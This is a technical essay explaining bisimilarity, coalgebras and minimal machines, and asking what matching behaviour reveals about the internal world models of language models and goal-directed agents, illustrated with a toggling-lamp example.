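# Bisimilarity and the structural faithfulness of learned world models

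## What do bisimilarity and structural faithfulness mean?

Bisimilarity is a notion of sameness for systems that move from state to state. Two states are bisimilar when they give the same output and each can match any step the other takes, so that the states they reach are also bisimilar, and so on. It is the standard notion of equivalence in the theory of concurrent programs, where engineers want to know whether an implementation behaves as its specification requires, even if the two differ internally. Caltais (2013), in *Coalgebraic Tools for Bisimilarity and Decorated Trace Semantics*, describes the underlying view that systems are black boxes and only their observable behaviour matters.

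A neural network that learns to predict sequences, such as a language model, may develop internal states that represent states of the process that generates its data, and may use them to produce its outputs. Researchers call these internal states a world model. A world model is structurally faithful to the extent that its organisation matches the world's. Whether a network whose outputs match its world perfectly must also match it internally depends on what "match" means in each case. A very small world is enough to define both meanings.

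### A lamp and three ways to track it

A lamp is initially off and receives a stream of tokens, each either "press" or "wait". "Press" toggles the lamp, and "wait" leaves it as it is. After every token, a display shows whether the lamp is "on" or "off". For the stream press, wait, press, press, the display shows on, on, off, on.

An engineer could build the logic behind the display in several ways. The smallest design has two states, off and on. "Press" switches between them, "wait" leaves the state unchanged, and the display shows the current state.

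A different design counts presses. Its state is a number n that starts at 0. "Press" adds one, "wait" leaves n unchanged, and the display shows "off" when n is even and "on" when n is odd. This machine has infinitely many states, and most of what it stores has no counterpart in the lamp. For example, it has separate states for 5 and 7 presses, which leave the lamp in the same state.

Instead of keeping a running summary, the engineer could store the whole history of tokens and look up the answer in a table with one row per history. Answering at the twentieth token alone takes 2^20 = 1,048,576 rows, one for each possible history of 20 tokens. Answering at every point up to and including the twentieth token takes 2,097,151 rows, including one for the empty history. A table that covers histories of every finite length needs infinitely many rows, and "the table" below means this idealised one.

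An observer who can only send tokens and read the display cannot tell the three designs apart. The interface is the set of inputs an observer may give and outputs the observer may see, and whether two systems behave alike depends on the interface. If the engineer added a second display showing the number of presses, the observer could tell the counter from the two-state machine.

### Systems, maps and bisimulations

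Each design is a transition system: a set of states with a rule for what each state outputs and which states can follow it. A coalgebra packs that rule into a single function. Let X be the set of states, I the set of inputs and O the set of outputs. Every state x has an output out(x) and, for each input i, a successor next(x, i). Together these give a function

c : X → O × X^I

where X^I is the set of all functions from I to X. For the two-state machine, c(off) is the pair of the output "off" and the little table "press leads to on, wait leads to off". Computer scientists call systems of this type Moore machines.

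The right-hand side has the form F(X) = O × X^I, and a coalgebra of type F is a set X with a function from X to F(X). Other choices of F give other kinds of system. Kurz (2006), in *Coalgebras and Their Logics*, lists C × X for a process that emits an endless stream of symbols from C, sets of labelled successors for systems with a choice of next step, and probability distributions over successors for random systems. F must be a functor, which means that it applies to functions between state sets as well as to the sets themselves, and preserves identity and composition. For the lamp, F turns a function h from X to Y into a function from F(X) to F(Y) that keeps the output the same and replaces each successor x with h(x).

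Renaming is what makes comparison possible. A homomorphism from one system to another is a function h on states for which stepping and renaming can happen in either order:

out(h(x)) = out(x) and next(h(x), i) = h(next(x, i)) for every input i.

Parity is a homomorphism from the counter to the two-state machine, since adding one to n flips its parity just as "press" swaps off and on. Counting the presses in a history is a homomorphism from the table to the counter. Composing the two gives a homomorphism from the table onto the two-state machine. There is no homomorphism from the two-state machine back to either one. If one mapped the machine into the counter and sent off to n, then n + 2 would have to equal n, because two presses bring the machine back to off.

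So two systems can be indistinguishable from outside even when a homomorphism exists in only one direction, or in neither. A bisimulation avoids this limitation by using a relation, which can pair one state with several, instead of a function. A bisimulation between two Moore machines is a relation R between their states such that, whenever R relates x to y, the outputs of x and y are equal and R also relates next(x, i) to next(y, i) for every input i. For the two-state machine and the counter, the relation that pairs off with every even number and on with every odd number is a bisimulation.

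| Related pair | Outputs | After "press" | After "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| off and n, n even | both "off" | on and n + 1, which is odd | off and n |
| on and n, n odd | both "on" | off and n + 1, which is even | on and n |

Every pair in the last two columns is also in R, and R contains the starting pair, off and 0. This completes the proof that the machines agree on every stream of every length. The proof doesn't require running the machines, even though R contains infinitely many pairs. *Matching-Logic-Based Understanding of Polynomial Functors and their Initial/Final Models Revisited* (Lucanu, 2026) derives the general form of this method, which proves that two states behave identically by finding a relation that contains them, preserves outputs and is closed under successors.

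When a state can have several successors under one input, the matching has to go both ways. Staton (2011), in *Relating coalgebraic notions of bisimulation*, recalls the classical condition that if R relates x to y, then for every step from x to some x′ there must be a step from y, with the same label, to some y′ that R relates to x′, and likewise with x and y exchanged. Peter Aczel and Nax Mendler gave a definition that works for any functor. Under their definition, a relation R is a bisimulation if R can itself be made into a system of the same type in such a way that the two projections, which pick out the left and right member of each pair, are homomorphisms. For the lamp, this joint system has states such as (on, 5), and each token updates both members of the pair.

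Bisimilarity is the largest bisimulation, and two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. One can also find it by starting with every pair of states, one from each system, and removing the pairs whose outputs differ. One then removes any pair with a successor pair that has already been removed, and repeats this step until nothing changes. Staton shows how this refinement parallels a standard construction of the final coalgebra, described below. For two finite systems it always stops after finitely many rounds, and for the lamp and the counter it stops after one.

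Refinement takes longer to detect a defective counter. Suppose the counter sticks at 1,000, so its display is right for the first 1,000 presses and wrong at the next one. The refinement keeps the starting pair for 1,001 rounds and removes it in the next. Bisimilarity is all-or-nothing, so the defective counter fails it just as a lamp that never lights does. A history table that stops at 20 tokens fails it too.

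### Final coalgebras and behavioural equivalence

The theory can also treat behaviours as the states of a system. For a given type of system there is often a final coalgebra, into which every other system of that type has exactly one homomorphism. For Moore machines, as Lucanu recounts, its states are all the functions f from finite input words to outputs. The output of state f is its value on the empty word. On input i, the machine moves from f to the function that sends each word w to f(iw), where iw is w with i put in front.

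The unique homomorphism maps each state to its complete behaviour, which is the function that gives, for each input word, what the display shows after the machine has received that word. The lamp's off state maps to the function that is "on" exactly when a word contains an odd number of presses, and its on state maps to the function that is "on" exactly when that number is even. Every even number in the counter maps to the same point as off, as does every row of the history table with an even number of presses. The final coalgebra is very large, but the states of all three designs map to only two of its points. Kurz explains that, in general, the final coalgebra contains one canonical representative for each class of bisimilar states.

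Behavioural equivalence generalises this picture to types that may have no final coalgebra. *Identity-Preserving Lax Extensions and Where to Find Them* (2024) gives the usual definition, under which states x and y are behaviourally equivalent if there are homomorphisms f and g from their systems into a third system with f(x) = g(y). For the lamp, the two-state machine can serve as the third system, with parity as one map and the identity as the other. The paper also notes that if a Markov chain, a system that jumps between states with fixed probabilities, has no outputs, then all its states are behaviourally equivalent. However complicated the jumps are, no observation can distinguish the states.

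A bisimulation is a joint system that projects onto the two systems being compared, whereas behavioural equivalence maps both into a common target. *How to write a coequation* (2021) restates Jan Rutten's lemma that the two notions coincide when the functor preserves weak pullbacks. To unpack this condition, let f and g map the states of X and Y into a common set, and call x and y matched if f(x) = g(y). Suppose a description of a step in X and a description of a step in Y become identical once f and g have renamed the states. The functor preserves weak pullbacks if, in every such case, some step over matched pairs projects onto both descriptions.

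This is easy to verify for the lamp's type. Two step descriptions can become identical only if their outputs are equal and their successors match under each input, so the pairs of successors already form the joint step. *How to write a coequation* lists this functor among those that qualify, and Staton adds the functor of probability distributions with finitely many possible outcomes.

Bisimilarity and behavioural equivalence are interchangeable for lamps and language models, but they can differ for other systems. Staton compares four definitions of bisimulation and cites an example by Aczel and Mendler, on ordinary sets, in which two of them differ. Flynn-Connolly, Basold and Ford (2026), in *Final coalgebras over R-modules*, give a small example with systems whose states can be added together and whose maps must respect addition. Outputs are integers modulo 4. A state e outputs 0 and moves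 to a state t, which outputs 2; the zero state outputs 0 and stays put. Their functor keeps future outputs only modulo 2, so the 2 that follows e counts as 0, and e is behaviourally equivalent to the zero state. But the two are not bisimilar, because a bisimulation that paired them would also have to pair t with the zero state, and the present outputs of those two states differ. They note that this never happens in the analogous systems on plain sets.

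### A language model as a coalgebra

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each token that could come next, a token being a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary V. As a coalgebra, its state is the prefix, its output is the next-token distribution, and its transition appends a token. Write V* for the set of finite strings of tokens, Δ(V) for the set of probability distributions over V, and p(· | u) for the model's distribution after the prefix u. Then the model is the function

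c : V* → Δ(V) × (V*)^V

that sends u to the distribution p(· | u) together with the rule "token a leads to ua". This is the lamp's type again, with tokens as inputs and whole distributions as outputs. All the randomness sits in the output. Once somebody has chosen the next token, whether by sampling from the model or by typing it in, the next state is certain. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) arrives at the same form, with deterministic transitions and random observations, in one of its descriptions of a brain's model of its environment.

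The results for Moore machines therefore carry over. *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) states them for any output space on which probability theory works. The final coalgebra consists of all functions from input words to outputs, and equivalence is equality of all future outputs. Two language models p and q that start from the empty prefix are therefore equivalent exactly when their next-token distributions agree after every prefix. To prove this directly, first suppose that p(· | u) = q(· | u) for every prefix u, and relate each prefix in one model to the same prefix in the other. Related states have equal outputs, and appending the same token to both gives another related pair, so the relation is a bisimulation. Conversely, suppose some bisimulation relates the two empty prefixes. Repeatedly appending the same token to both shows that it relates every prefix in one model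 to the same prefix in the other, so their outputs agree after every prefix.

Using prefixes as states is somewhat suspect because it fits every language model, regardless of what happens inside the network. It is the same history-table design we saw with the lamp. An analyst could instead use the network's activations, the numbers its units hold, as the states. This would give a different coalgebra with the same behaviour.

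"Every prefix" is also a stronger condition than it may appear, because it includes prefixes that nobody would write. People often compare models by the distribution over texts, and that comparison covers less. Let P(u) be the probability that a text from model p begins with u. It is the product of the model's next-token probabilities along u, so the model's prediction after u satisfies

p(a | u) = P(ua) / P(u), provided that P(u) is greater than zero.

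If two models give the same distribution over texts, this formula implies that they agree after every prefix u of positive probability, but they may differ after prefixes where P(u) is zero.

Suppose the training texts are logs of the lamp, such as "press on wait on press off", in which each token is "press" or "wait" with equal chance and is followed by the display's report. No log begins "press off". Given that impossible opening, one model might continue as though the lamp were off, and another as though it were on. Both models can reproduce the distribution of real logs exactly, but they are not bisimilar, because an observer can type in "press off" and see them continue differently. The lamp's behavior can't determine which model is right, since the lamp never produces that opening. Most openings are impossible in this way. A log of 20 tokens with their reports is 40 words long, and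 the four words of this vocabulary form 2^80 strings of that length, of which 2^20, or about one in a billion billion, are possible logs.

Most language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so for them the gap takes an approximate form. A prefix to which the model gives a negligible probability has almost no effect on the comparison of text distributions, so the model's predictions after it can be nearly anything. Trace equivalence has the same limitation because it compares only the probabilities of output sequences.

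### Four respects of structural faithfulness

Bisimilarity deliberately does not constrain a system's internal structure. In *Structure vs. Observation*, Tsampas and Karamlou (2021) end their introduction to this theory by asking whether a thing is best defined by its parts or by its observable actions. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* addresses a version of this question in neuroscience, arguing that the brain's model must match the environment's behaviour to predict sensory input successfully, but need not copy its structure. Some proponents of predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, hold instead that this prediction leads the brain's model to mirror the environment's structure.

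The same is true of a network that tracks the lamp, and "mirrors the structure" is too coarse to describe what such a network might do. Let h be the network's activations after some token. The lamp and h can agree in up to four respects.

The weakest is state content, which means that the lamp's state can be read from the activations h. Formally, there is a function r, called a reading, such that r(h) is the lamp's state, on or off. Researchers usually look for r by training a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen variable from activations. How much a successful reading means depends on which functions are allowed as r. If any function is allowed, the history table passes, because the history determines the lamp's state. But r then has to count the presses itself, since the table supplies only the history.

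State dynamics adds the requirement that the reading stay correct after each update. If the network turns h into h′ on receiving token a, then r(h′) must be the state that the lamp enters when it receives a in state r(h). This is the transition half of the homomorphism equation, with r as the map. A reading that is correct after every possible history automatically meets this requirement on the activations those histories produce. In practice nobody checks every history, so the requirement can still rule out a reading that was correct on all the histories checked. On the defective counter, for example, parity is a correct reading for 1,000 presses and fails at the next update. The requirement also applies to activations that no history produces, such as those an experimenter sets by hand.

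A network can meet both conditions without using what it stores. For example, it might keep the lamp's state in a single unit and update that unit correctly, but compute the display from a separate press counter. A probe could read the state from the unit without error, yet overwriting the unit would not change the display. A network causally uses its stored state only if changing that state changes later outputs as the same change in the lamp would. If an experimenter replaces off with on, the display should show "on" after a "wait", "off" after a "press", and so on through every later token. Researchers usually make this requirement precise with causal abstraction, a mapping from a network to a simpler algorithm under which interventions on the two have matching effects.

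Component structure requires that parts of the network correspond to parts of the world. Suppose there are two lamps, A and B, each with its own "press" token. A network might store the state of lamp A in one unit and lamp B in another. It could also store lamp A in unit 1 and use unit 2 to record whether the lamps differ, so that pressing A flips both units and pressing B flips only unit 2. This second network is faithful in the other three respects: the two units together determine both lamps, the updates are always right, and suitable changes to the pair alter the display as they should. But it lacks component structure, because no unit corresponds to lamp B. If an experimenter overwrites unit 1 alone to switch lamp A, both lamps switch.

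All four respects concern how a network relates to its world. Whether an explanation of the network is faithful to the network is a separate question. For the network with the idle unit, the explanation "it stores the lamp's state in this unit and displays it" predicts every output and describes the lamp correctly, but it is false of the network, because the display depends on the counter. For the defective counter, the explanation "it counts presses up to 1,000 and then sticks" is accurate, although the counter is unfaithful to the lamp. An experiment that confirms this second explanation gives no reason to trust the counter at press 1,001.

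## Does matching behaviour determine a model's internal states?

If deterministic machines have the same behaviour and each of their states can arise in use, they all map onto one smallest machine. The behaviour determines nothing else about them. The answer is less exact for random systems, and even less exact for systems whose behaviour only nearly matches.

### The smallest machine with a given behaviour

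A behaviour f assigns an output f(w) to each input word w. After a machine with behaviour f reads w, its remaining behaviour is the function f_w, where f_w(v) = f(wv). Different words can give the same function. The minimal machine for f has one state for each distinct f_w and starts in f. State f_w outputs f_w(empty word) and moves to f_wi on input i. This machine is the part of the final coalgebra that inputs can reach from f.

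The lamp has two such functions, one for an even number of presses so far and one for an odd number, so its minimal machine is the two-state machine.

Let M be a Moore machine that starts in a state with behaviour f and whose states are all reachable, meaning that some input word leads to each of them from the start. Then exactly one homomorphism from M to the minimal machine takes start to start, and it covers the whole minimal machine. It sends each state x to f_w, where w is any word that leads to x. The choice of w does not matter, because if w and u both lead to x, then M gives the same output after wv as after uv for every v, so f_w = f_u. The map preserves outputs because x outputs f(w), which is f_w(empty word). It preserves transitions because input i takes x to the state that wi reaches, which the map sends to f_wi. It covers the whole minimal machine because every f_w is the image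 of the state that w reaches in M. It is unique because any homomorphism that takes start to start must also take the state that w reaches in M to the state that w reaches in the minimal machine.

If no two states of M have the same future, this map is also one-to-one, so it only renames states. The minimal machine is therefore unique up to isomorphism. Conversely, homomorphisms preserve behaviour, so any machine has behaviour f if a homomorphism maps it onto the minimal machine and sends its start state to the minimal machine's start state. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, proves a more general theorem that allows random outputs. The paper illustrates such maps with a four-state machine that reduces to a lamp-like two-state machine.

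The theorem requires every state to be reachable by some sequence of inputs. An engineer could add a third state to the two-state lamp machine, one that displays "on" forever and that no input leads to. No state of the minimal machine behaves like that, so the extra state cannot be mapped to any of them. Most of the activation patterns that a neural network could hold are never produced by any input, so the theorem does not cover them either.

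### What the minimal machine leaves open

Matching behaviour does not determine the number of states, since a counter that wraps round after any even number of presses also implements the lamp. Nor does it determine the transitions between states, even among machines of equal size. One four-state machine counts presses modulo 4. Another stores the lamp's state and a spare bit that flips at every "wait". Both map onto the two-state machine, but "wait" always changes the second machine's state and never the first's, so renaming the states cannot turn one machine into the other.

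Matching behaviour also leaves open how each state is divided into parts. Suppose an engineer builds the ring from two switches, each set to 0 or 1. If the four states in order are 00, 01, 10 and 11, the right-hand switch is 1 exactly when the lamp is on. If they are 00, 01, 11 and 10, the lamp is on exactly when the switches differ, and neither switch alone gives any information about the lamp. The two designs are isomorphic as transition systems, so a theorem about only states and transitions cannot distinguish them.

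The theorem also does not limit how complicated the homomorphism is. Let r₁, r₂, r₃, … be a fixed sequence of bits. A machine could store the number t of tokens received so far and a bit that equals the lamp's state when r_t is 0 and the opposite state when r_t is 1. To recover the lamp's state, the homomorphism must compute r_t, and the engineer can choose a sequence that makes this arbitrarily difficult. Someone who looked at the stored bit without knowing r_t might see only noise.

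The history table is the extreme case, because there the map alone tracks the lamp. If a network reproduces a behaviour exactly, its reachable states must map homomorphically onto the minimal machine, so the existence of such a map is no evidence about the network beyond its behaviour. It is informative only if the map is restricted, for example to one that a linear probe can compute.

The world is also just one of the systems that could produce its observable behaviour. Suppose the lamp has two filaments that alternate each time it is lit. The real lamp then has four states arranged in a ring, but the display shows only whether it is on or off. A network that tracks the ring is closer to the real lamp than one that tracks only on and off, but their outputs don't reveal the difference.

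### Random worlds

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study the same question for random systems. They want to build simulated environments for testing AI agents before deployment. An agent experiences only how outputs depend on its actions, so the designer can use any model with the right behaviour, and may prefer one that needs less computation.

Their models are transducers. In state s, given action a, a transducer outputs y and moves to state s′ with probability κ(s′, y | s, a). Its starting state may also be random. Someone who has seen every action and output may still not know which state the transducer is in, whereas a language model's next state is certain once the next token is known.

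Two transducers can have different internal states and still be impossible to tell apart from outside. For example, a broken display shows either "on" forever or "off" forever, with equal probability, whatever anyone presses. One transducer for this display has two states, stuck-on and stuck-off, and starts in either with probability 1/2. Another starts in a third, undecided state, shows "on" or "off" with equal probability at the first step, and moves to the matching stuck state.

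Rosas and colleagues define a bisimulation on a transducer as an equivalence relation on its states. Under each action, two states in the same class must have the same probability of giving output y and moving into class C, for every y and C. This joint probability has to match, not just the separate probabilities of the output and the next class. The printed definition lists the two separately, but the proofs use the probability of the next class given the output. For example, a state could output "on" or "off" at random and then move to one of the stuck states, chosen by a second, independent toss. Its output probabilities and its next-state probabilities would match those of the undecided state, but its second output could differ from its first, while the undecided state's second output always repeats its first.

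A reduction is a homomorphism onto another transducer that leaves actions and outputs unchanged. Rosas and colleagues prove that a map is a reduction exactly when the relation "these two states have the same image" is a bisimulation. Merging bisimilar states therefore never changes the behaviour, but it may not produce the smallest model. In the three-state transducer, all three states have different futures, so none can be merged. Two states would still be enough, because the undecided state's future is the average of the other two states' futures.

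The table below makes this kind of redundancy visible. Each entry is the probability that the display shows the row's history followed by the column's continuation.

| History | Nothing more | then "on" | then "off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "on" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "off" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The top row is the sum of the other two, so only two rows are independent. Longer histories and continuations add no further independent rows. The full, infinite table is called the Hankel matrix. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is 2. No transducer for a behaviour can have fewer states than this rank.

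For some behaviours, no ordinary transducer can be reduced to that number. Rosas and colleagues reach it by allowing quasi-probabilities, which still add up to 1 but may be negative. A generalised model of this kind calculates output probabilities by multiplying matrices, as an ordinary one does, and a linear transformation can always remove its redundant dimensions. However, its states no longer describe ways the world could be. A state with "probability" −0.2 has no interpretation, and a computer cannot simulate the model by sampling one state after another.

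Cifuentes notes that these smallest linear models are unique only up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. If x and y serve as coordinates, then x + y and x − y work equally well. So even choosing the smallest model does not determine how its state divides into parts.

### Predictive models

A model is predictive if its state contains no information about the future beyond what past actions and outputs provide. The three-state model of the broken display is predictive, but the two-state model is not, because its state is already "on" or "off" before anyone has seen an output.

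As with deterministic machines, the behaviour of a predictive model determines its minimal form. This minimal predictive model, also called the epsilon-transducer, has one state for each group of histories that give the same probabilities for all future outputs under all future actions. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging the bisimilar states of any predictive model gives the epsilon-transducer, up to renaming of states. For the broken display, the groups are "nothing seen yet", "on seen" and "off seen", so the minimal predictive model has three states, while the smallest transducer has two. Some worlds with finitely many hidden states have infinitely many predictive states.

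This theorem matters for neural networks because a language model's activations are a function of the text so far, which makes any such network predictive. Rosas and colleagues conclude that refining the beliefs of any optimal predictor must lead to the epsilon-transducer, whatever world model the predictor uses. However, this refinement is a mathematical operation that an analyst can carry out on paper, even if the network never performs it. The history table is also an optimal predictor. Rosas and colleagues compare the model that stores its whole history to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget, and that model also reduces to the epsilon-transducer.

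They use these results to describe a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. Quasi-probabilities give the fewest states, but those states are opaque. The epsilon-transducer may need many more, but an agent could work out each state as it goes along, so the model marks the limit of what the agent can learn through its interface. To trace the causes of a bad outcome, the designer may want a model that runs backwards, but not every transducer can be reversed. For example, if a channel outputs the action it received one step earlier, its reverse would have to output each action before receiving it.

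Rosas and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only the colour of the top card. The physical model needs a state for each of the 13! orders, about 6.2 billion. Rosas and colleagues put the predictive model at roughly 13² states, which count the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle. This is a little too low, because the cards come round again in the same order, so the sequence of colours also matters. Recording the full sequence still takes fewer than 2¹⁴ = 16,384 states. These states describe what the robot could know about the deck, while the physical model's states describe the deck itself. Both models behave identically, so "the internal states match the world" could mean that they match either model.

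### When behaviour only nearly matches

Trained networks match their worlds approximately at best, so the exact theorems are useful only if they extend to small errors. Cifuentes measures error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. An ε-reduction is a map from one transducer's states to another's under which the starting distributions differ by at most ε. For every state and action, the joint distributions of output and next state must also differ by at most ε under the map.

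Similar structure implies similar behaviour over a limited number of steps. If an ε-reduction exists between two transducers, their output distributions over n steps differ by at most (n + 1)ε. With ε = 0.001, the difference over 100 steps is at most 0.101. Over an unlimited number of steps, the difference can approach 1, however small ε is.

The converse fails for ordinary transducers, even when the behaviours are identical. Cifuentes shows this with two machines that accept two actions, here called "left" and "right". Both output a dollar sign and then show one random bit forever. The simpler machine tosses one coin and shows the result, whatever the action. The other tosses two coins, and the next action determines which one it reads and repeats from then on. An observer can read only one coin, so the two machines behave identically. But if the two coins land differently, the second machine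 is in a state where one action would show 0 and the other would show 1. The simpler machine has no such state. Cifuentes proves that any transducer to which both machines reduce must differ from at least one of them by an error of 1/2 or more. If that transducer must also have the same behaviour as the two machines, the error is 1, the largest possible.

The two machines differ in what would have happened if the observer had taken the other action. A single run can't reveal this difference, and rerunning the machine doesn't help, because it tosses the coins again. An experimenter who could copy the machine's internal state and try both actions from that state would see the difference.

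The results for minimal linear models are more encouraging. If a behaviour's Hankel matrix has finite rank, and a second behaviour differs from it by at most a sufficiently small ε over any number of steps, then the second behaviour's minimal linear model maps onto the first's with an error of at most 2Γε. The constant Γ depends only on the first behaviour and is large when its Hankel matrix is close to one of lower rank. For the broken display, the rows "on" and "off" and the columns "nothing more" and "then on" give Γ = 6. A behaviour within 0.001 of the display's therefore has a minimal linear model within 0.012 of the display's, in the norm that Cifuentes uses. This guarantee covers only minimal models. Larger linear models also reduce to the minimal one, but there is no uniform bound on the error, and a trained network can predict well without being minimal.

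Minimal predictive models need a stricter notion of closeness. For example, one process might be a fair coin tossed forever, and another might behave like a fair coin unless its first 20 outputs are all 0, in which case it outputs 0 forever. The two behaviours differ by 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million. The fair coin has a single predictive state, but the other process has a state that is certain to output 0, so any map from its predictive model to the fair coin's has an error of at least 1/2.

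To exclude such cases, Cifuentes uses a distance that compares predictions after every possible history, however rare. Let Δ be the smallest difference between the futures of any two predictive states of the first behaviour. If the second behaviour is within ε of the first under this distance, and ε is less than both 1 and Δ/2, then every predictive model of the second behaviour has an ε-reduction to the minimal predictive model of the first.

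This distance takes its maximum value of 1 whenever one behaviour allows a history that the other rules out. A log of the real lamp never opens with "press off", but a language model trained on such logs normally gives every token some probability. The two are then at distance 1, and the theorem does not apply, however well the model predicts real logs. Cifuentes presents the positive results as theoretical support for the idea that networks trained on similar data converge on similar representations. That support depends on the assumption that networks contain transducers of the right kind, which the theorems do not establish.

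### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The behaviour of agents that pursue goals might reveal more about their internal states than the behaviour of systems that only predict. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue against this with a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. They use "world model" to mean an approximation to the world's transition probabilities, whatever form it takes inside the agent.

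They assume a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from s to s′ under action a does not change over time. The agent sees the full state, and its deterministic policy maps the history and current goal to an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach state s eventually, then be in s′ at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the length of its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, where δ is its failure rate.

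Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a faulty lamp's switch turns it on with probability 0.7. The experimenter sets a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways. If its first action is "press", it succeeds when at most k of the next 100 presses on the unlit lamp turn it on. If its first action is "wait", it succeeds when more than k do. A perfect agent waits when k is 69 or less and presses when k is 70 or more. The experimenter can infer the probability 0.7 from this change at 70, without looking inside the agent or watching the lamp.

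For P = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the error bound is about 0.065 at depth 101 and 0.0065 at depth 10,001. A failure rate of 1/2 raises the bound at depth 101 to 0.092. For a rare transition with P = 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so even a very capable agent may be badly wrong about unlikely events. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent only at goals about the very next step, its policy places no useful limit on any transition probability.

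They also tested the method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the competence assumption. Even so, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

Cifuentes (2026) shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that two of the assumptions are unnecessary. The theorem extends to agents that act randomly, provided that δ is below 1/2. This limit is needed because an agent that chooses its side of each bet by tossing a fair coin still achieves at least half of the best success rate, but nothing can be learned from its choices. For agents that do not randomise, simpler goals with only two sequences to choose between are enough, and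 the error shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n.

The same paper extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states and the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The goals have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can choose its actions at random, and it only has to get the bet right. If the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem fail.

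The theorem shows only a limited amount about an agent's internal organisation because the method uses only the policy. It gives the same answer for any two agents with the same policy, however different they are inside, and so does any other calculation from behaviour. Richens and colleagues are clear that they prove a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They aim to recover the world's true dynamics, which may differ from whatever model the agent uses.

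The experimenter also supplies the list of world states, so the method cannot show how the agent divides the world into states. It also cannot recover some of the world's causal structure. If a state consists of two variables and one influences the other within a single step, the transition probabilities generally fit either direction of influence, and an agent can be optimal for every goal without representing which direction is correct.

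The proof requires little organisation inside the agent, because an agent built from lookup tables could pass every test that the proof uses. The proof uses only about n goals for each transition. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, so with 100 goals for each, a table of 200,000 one-bit entries holds every first choice. Another 20 × 19 = 380 entries give the action that leads towards each state from each other state. The first table contains the transition probabilities, as the points at which its entries switch from one bet to the other, but the agent never calculates with them.

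Competence at every goal of depth n would rule out such a table in practice, because the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with n, as Cifuentes points out. An agent of realistic size would have to compute its choices from something more compact. This size limit is a good reason to expect some internal organisation, but it does not determine which one. Two compact agents could store the same probabilities in ways as different as the two pairs of switches that implement the ring.

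## What can behaviour reveal about a world with hidden states?

The lamp's display shows the lamp's entire state. But when part of a world's state is hidden, even if it is only one coin toss, that world can produce exactly the same texts as another world without being bisimilar to it.

### An early coin and a late coin

Suppose two worlds each produce a two-token text, "a" followed by "b" or "c". In both, a hidden fair coin determines the second token, with heads giving "b" and tails giving "c". The early world starts in state E and tosses the coin before it emits "a", while the late world starts in state L and tosses the coin afterwards.

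| State | Emits | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| E (early start) | nothing | H or T, probability 1/2 each |
| H (heads) | "a" | B |
| T (tails) | "a" | C |
| L (late start) | nothing | A |
| A (not yet tossed) | "a" | B or C, probability 1/2 each |
| B | "b" | the text ends |
| C | "c" | the text ends |

In the early world, the route E, H, B produces "ab" and the route E, T, C produces "ac", each with probability 1/2. In the late world, the routes L, A, B and L, A, C produce the same two texts with the same probabilities, so the two worlds are trace equivalent.

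E and L are not bisimilar. Bisimilar states of a random world must emit the same token and have the same probability of moving into each class of bisimilar states. B and C emit different tokens, so they belong to different classes. The probability of moving to B is 1 from H, 0 from T and 1/2 from A, so these three states also belong to different classes. E moves into H's class half of the time and L never does, so they fail the second condition.

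Suppose a reader knows how one of these worlds works but sees only its text. The reader's belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the text so far. After "a", a reader of the early world gives H and T probability 1/2 each, while a reader of the late world is certain of A. The two beliefs still agree on everything the reader could use. Both give heads a probability of 1/2, whether or not the coin has landed, and both make "b" and "c" equally likely. The minimal predictive model from the previous section is the same for both worlds, with a single state for "a seen".

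The same applies to a network that reads the text. Its activations after "a" depend only on the tokens, so they are identical in every text from the early world. No probe on these activations can tell how the coin has landed with better than chance accuracy, however well the network predicts the text.

Kwiatkowska and Norman (1998), in *A Testing Equivalence for Reactive Probabilistic Processes*, discuss nearly the same pair of processes and argue that bisimilarity is too fine because it separates them. They argue that the time of the toss doesn't affect how the coin lands, so no realistic test could tell the processes apart. They accept that timing may matter when the surroundings can influence the random choice.

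### Trace equivalence and bisimilarity

Bisimilar worlds always produce the same texts with the same probabilities. The coin worlds also do this, although they are not bisimilar, because "a" does not reveal which state the early world is in.

If every token fixes the next state, the converse holds. As with language models, two such worlds with the same distribution over texts have the same next-token probabilities after every prefix that can occur. Pairing the states they reach after each of these prefixes therefore gives a bisimulation. *Determinacy → (observation equivalence = trace equivalence)* (1985) gives the corresponding result for parallel processes without probabilities that are determinate, meaning that all possible results of an experiment are equivalent.

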